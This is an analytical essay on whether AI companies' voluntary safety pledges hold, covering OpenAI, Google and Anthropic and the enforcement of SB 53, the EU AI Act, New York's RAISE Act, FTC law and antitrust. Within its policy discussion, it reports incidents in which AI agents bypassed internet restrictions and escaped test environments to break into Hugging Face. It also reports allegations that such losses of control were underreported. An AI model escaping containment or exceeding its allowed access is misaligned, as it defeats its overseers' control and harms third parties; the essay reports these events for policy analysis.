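In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured to date on the problem over the next four years. Unlike most AI promises, this one included a number, but outsiders could not check it because OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had or how it allocated that power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and said it had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team.

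The wording had also limited the promise from the start, because "to date" restricted it to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of the original amount is a tenth of the total after one year and a fortieth after three. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while the share going to safety research became very small.

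In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. The clause resembles Anthropic's 2024 escape clause, but it applies only after a rival has released a system. Critics saw it as an invitation to race. But stating the conditions for retreat in advance, with a duty to announce it, gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, which they lack when a company rewrites its whole policy.

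Google's pledge was unconditional. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a contract to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage, the company published a set of AI principles. These listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. The new principles refer to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

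The employees who protested in 2018 won the pledge by threatening to leave or make trouble, and by 2025 Google had much less to fear from them. Vernon's obsolescing bargain describes the same kind of shift in bargaining power between a mining company and its host country. The employees got nothing in exchange when Google removed the list, which makes this the clearest erosion of the three. A flat ban on weapons work is also much easier to check than a promise of human oversight.

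### The pauses of 2026

In September 2026 an AI agent in one of OpenAI's training runs bypassed the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI responded by pausing the training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company said in October it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training.

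None of OpenAI's published promises clearly required this. Its 2025 framework bases the company's duties on a model's capabilities, but the September incident was a failure of containment. The closest is the pledge OpenAI and others made in Seoul not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, but that pledge lets the company decide whether it has reached a threshold.

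No such incident prompted Anthropic's delay. In September, its chief executive called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), saying that risk prevention needed time to keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Axios reported the delay the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

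The Responsible Scaling Policy, at least through version 3.3, did not require the delay. The essay says that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard for the next generation, so the requirement was new. The promise to wait while in the lead does not seem to apply either. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Amodei describing the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic used the freedom to pause that version 3.1 had spelled out.

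The 2026 pauses are awkward for both sides of the February argument. Semafor reported that month that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind thought no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, but nine months later Anthropic briefly slowed down alone. On the other side, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, had written that they abandon every promise of an expensive precaution "as soon as the bill comes due". The pauses do not refute this, because nobody had promised them. They fit Mowshowitz's remark in April that there was more hope in a company taking a stand now than in its promise to take one later.

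Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who published the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Their model has many uncertain inputs, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals have not stopped. The group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), calls the essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough, and argues that making the risks very small would take years of slowdown and an international agreement. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial. Both may be right, because he is measuring the loss of position in a close race, while they are estimating when somebody will build a dangerous system.

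The same essay contains a new voluntary commitment that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer inadequate almost beyond words. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations separate today's models from the most dangerous ones, in which case the waiting periods would add up to 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for each model, according to Parekh (2026), a newsletter writer relaying a Reuters report. The two positions are consistent if the law would also bind competitors, and Anthropic describes the 14 days as an experiment.

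Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The trigger for this if-then commitment is the company's own belief, with no test or threshold that anyone else could observe.

Twelve days before the essay, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers cited the February decision to drop the unilateral pause commitment. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so the number is better evidence of distrust than of agreement on what Anthropic should do.

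### What the histories reveal about motive

The Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic's restrictions on military use did not start the revision that became version 3.0. Karnofsky began pressing for the change in February 2025, and Thomas says that employees could read near-final drafts for at least three months before its release. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* discussed version 3.0 alongside the campaign, which was at its height in the month of release. The board approved the revision only shortly before publication, so Pentagon pressure could have affected when it did so.

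Statements by insiders are less decisive, partly because they differ. Anthropic's policy attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each company would be more careful if the others were. Karnofsky writes that he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem, because some companies would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. The announcement stresses the unfavourable politics, while he says that these were not new and that he mainly wanted to correct design flaws. He acknowledges the difference and believes both accounts are honest. Everyone involved also has money at stake. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and many employees own shares. What he wrote before 2025 therefore deserves more weight than what he remembers now, and his earlier writing supports him on the escape clauses.

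The motive for the November delay is even harder to settle. Amodei had argued for slowing down two months before the critical statement appeared, which suggests conviction. But a desire for public goodwill would have led to the same decision. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and Parekh reports that their price rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost much. This is weak evidence, since it covers only one morning's trading and the essay contained other news. In April Mowshowitz promised to admit error in public if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The delay was six weeks and the share price rose after the announcement, so it does not obviously meet that test.

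It is also unclear what the old promise would have done. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to protect its most capable models against state-backed thieves once those models crossed the higher thresholds, and Karnofsky thought this might require a pause of years. He wrote in February that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing those thresholds within two years. Anthropic no longer has to determine whether the model it held back in November would have crossed them.

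## What makes an AI company's pledge enforceable

California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic withdrew its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026. The law did not prevent the withdrawal because it lets a developer change a promise if it publishes the change and a reason. The European Union and New York have also given published frameworks legal force. Older laws against deceiving the public cover what a company said about its safety work before changing a commitment.

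### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 applies in full to a "large frontier developer". *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines this as a company that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the use of models inside the company.

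The law's requirement that a developer "comply with" its own framework turns a voluntary commitment into a legal duty. If a developer commits in its framework to a test before every release and then skips it, the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can bring that case, so a customer or campaign group that spots a breach has to persuade the state to act.

The duty is only as firm as the developer's wording. The law requires a framework to describe how the company approaches outside assessment, but it does not require an assessment. A developer that writes "we may consult outside experts" can hardly breach its framework by consulting none. The law therefore gives companies a reason to prefer the discretionary phrases that SaferAI found in most promises to pause.

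The law gives a developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification. It does not require an official to approve the justification, and it does not forbid a weaker framework. It also does not define a material change or require a list of changes. Zhu found that the share of changes companies left unidentified was no lower in the five revisions after the law took effect (67%) than in the three before it (60%). Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each change with its direction.

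It is unclear which of a company's documents SB 53 makes binding. Anthropic's best-known promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but Williams and Freund note that it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties. The law defines a framework broadly enough that a court might count both. If a court counted only the compliance document, a company could keep that document modest and make its ambitious promises elsewhere, where they would not bind it. Zhu found a changelog covering four versions of Anthropic's compliance document, but the company had withdrawn the first three from its website, so readers cannot check what changed.

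Other provisions cover breaches that outsiders would not see. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Staff who work on severe risks can report violations to the Attorney General. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's new Risk Reports broadly match what the Californian and European rules already require companies to tell officials. This overlap makes the reports less valuable as compensation for the lost pause commitment, although they are public and the official submissions are confidential.

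Legislators weakened SB 53 before they passed it. An analysis from the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Another amendment made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. As passed, the law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

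That limit mattered within a year. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was hurt. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

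The duty to follow a framework may have more effect than the duty to report incidents. In September the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). No court has ruled on the allegation, but the law is best suited to this kind of breach because anyone can check whether a promised document exists.

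### The European Union and New York

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it is based on a law, the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks that could affect the whole Union. Developers can show that they comply by signing the Code, and those that refuse to sign, as Meta did, can show it in another way.

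Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year, explain in a changelog how and why each update changed the text, and send the update to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days. Zhu points out that the AI Office therefore already has all the information it needs to identify changes a company failed to mention.

A developer may loosen its framework under these rules too. Unlike in California, however, it still has a statutory duty to reduce systemic risk, whatever the framework says. An accurate changelog would not protect a company that removed a safeguard without an adequate replacement. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine such a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's tolerance for risk is still untested.

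New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law and a nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Both states exempt these reports from their public records laws, so outsiders will not be able to compare a company's incidents with its promises.

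Large developers must also register with a new state office, which opened its portal on 10 November. A week later the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

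| | California | European Union | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2027 |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney General, alongside a new state office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million |
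| May a developer loosen its framework? | Yes, with a published reason within 30 days | Yes, with a changelog and notice, but it must still reduce systemic risk | Probably, since developers write their own frameworks there too |

In the invented pause pledge used earlier, pausing would have cost the company $3 billion and breaking its word would have cost it $2 billion in reputation, so a fine would have to exceed $1 billion to change its decision. At California's maximum rate, that would take more than 1,000 violations. The European fine, at 3% of turnover, would reach $1 billion for any company with a turnover above about $33 billion. The American penalties are large enough to get documents published, but on these figures they would not make a company keep an expensive promise.

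### Deception law

Consumer protection law covers any public statement a business makes, even a voluntary one. The FTC considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

This test works better for descriptions than for promises. "We test our models in isolated environments" is true or false on the day a company publishes it. "We will pause if our models become dangerous" is about the future, so a later change of mind does not make it a lie unless the company never intended to pause. Openly revising a statement therefore ends liability for what comes next, but does not remove liability for a false description that people have already relied on.

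In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and the FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law. Duball notes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were starting to adopt President Trump's self-regulatory safety framework. Deception law will also apply to whatever they say under that framework.

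The FTC usually cannot obtain a fine for a company's first deception, but it can put the company under an order and seek penalties for violations. In 2012 it settled charges that Facebook had misled users about privacy, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. The penalty was far larger than anything SB 53 allows, but it came seven years after the order.

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing, missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.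 The complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies.

OpenAI acknowledged in August that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of its own research infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). According to California's complaint, OpenAI also admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. No court has ruled on the allegation that OpenAI's safety statements were misleading.

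OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it had produced since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This answers the charge of carelessness better than the charge of deception, because a statement about constant oversight can be false even if other labs have the same difficulty controlling their models.

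The title page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, with a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. That is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it found one for each of 400,000 misled users, the maximum for one defendant would be $1 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

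The nuisance claim concerns danger to the public and does not depend on any promise. California could therefore win an order against OpenAI without the court deciding whether a safety pledge is enforceable.

A company can avoid liability for deception by saying less. SB 53 limits this by making the framework compulsory.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

None of these laws makes it cheaper to keep a promise while competitors carry on. A mutual promise might, because in the invented example a pause by rivals cut the cost of pausing from $3 billion to $1 billion. If a company with one rival puts the chance that its rival will pause at p, the expected cost of pausing, in billions of dollars, is

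1 × p + 3 × (1 − p) = 3 − 2p.

When p is above one half, this is less than the $2 billion cost of breaking the promise, so a mutual promise can help simply by making each side more confident that the other will keep it.

A company with several rivals has more difficulty staying confident that all of them will pause. If three rivals are each 75% likely to pause, independently of one another, the chance that all three do is 0.75³, or about 42%. If one rival carrying on is enough to bring back the full disadvantage of pausing alone, nobody pauses. Each rival would have to seem about 80% likely to pause for the chance that all three do to exceed one half.

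The promise also has to hold when a company could gain by overtaking the others. If continuing while the others pause would earn a company an extra $1.5 billion, breaking its promise would cost it only $0.5 billion on balance, and the company would break the promise even if it were certain that the others would pause. The companies would then need inspections and penalties, in effect a contract.

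A contract between competing AI companies to pause development might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products resembles an agreement to restrict supply. Safety is an uncertain defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was harmful. Courts are more tolerant of common technical standards and weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. A shared testing method therefore carries much less legal risk than a shared pause.

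Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported.

The subscribers' case is difficult because antitrust plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and similar public opinions are weak evidence of one. Companies may also lawfully ask the government for regulation together. But public remarks can still create legal risk. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, of using a call with stock analysts to invite its main rival to end a price war. A chief executive who announces "we will pause if our competitors do" makes an offer similar in form, though for a very different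 purpose.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for an antitrust waiver. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published answers from antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. Each can also slow down on its own, as Anthropic did that month. If a statute imposed the same delay on every company, they would not need an agreement.

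The two sides may disagree less than it seems, because Altman is talking about sharing research and test methods, while the legal risk is greatest for a joint pause. The subscribers' suit could discourage both, since even an unsuccessful case is expensive to defend and gives a company that never wanted to slow down a respectable reason to refuse.

### The AI Act's postponed dates

Even when a statute replaces a pledge, the date its duties begin can still change. The AI Act became law in August 2024, with its duties set to begin in stages. Its strictest general rules apply to "high-risk" systems, whose makers must manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight.

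| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, nine months before the first deadline. The technical standards explaining how to comply were late, and some member states had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission was also trying to reduce the burden of digital regulation, which businesses blamed for Europe's weak position in AI.

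The Commission first proposed that the duties apply some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the dates in the table. Parliament and the member states kept those dates but dropped the condition, which gave companies more certainty and took the decision on timing away from the Commission.

If legislators had done nothing, the duties would have begun in August 2026, so the companies that wanted more time needed a new law, and they got one. Inaction would also have favored opponents of copyright extension and of renewing surveillance powers.

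The reasons for the delay were public and partly sound, since a company cannot follow an unfinished standard. But the standards were late partly because industry experts and officials on the drafting committees missed their own deadlines, and the people the rules protect, such as job applicants screened by software, gained nothing from waiting. The same amending law also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which is a real benefit, but mostly to a different group.

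The postponement did not change the duties on general-purpose models, so the Code of Practice and the Commission's power to fine are unaffected. SB 53 may be less stable. Congress could override it, as several bills to bar state AI laws would do, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. Any update could widen or narrow the law.
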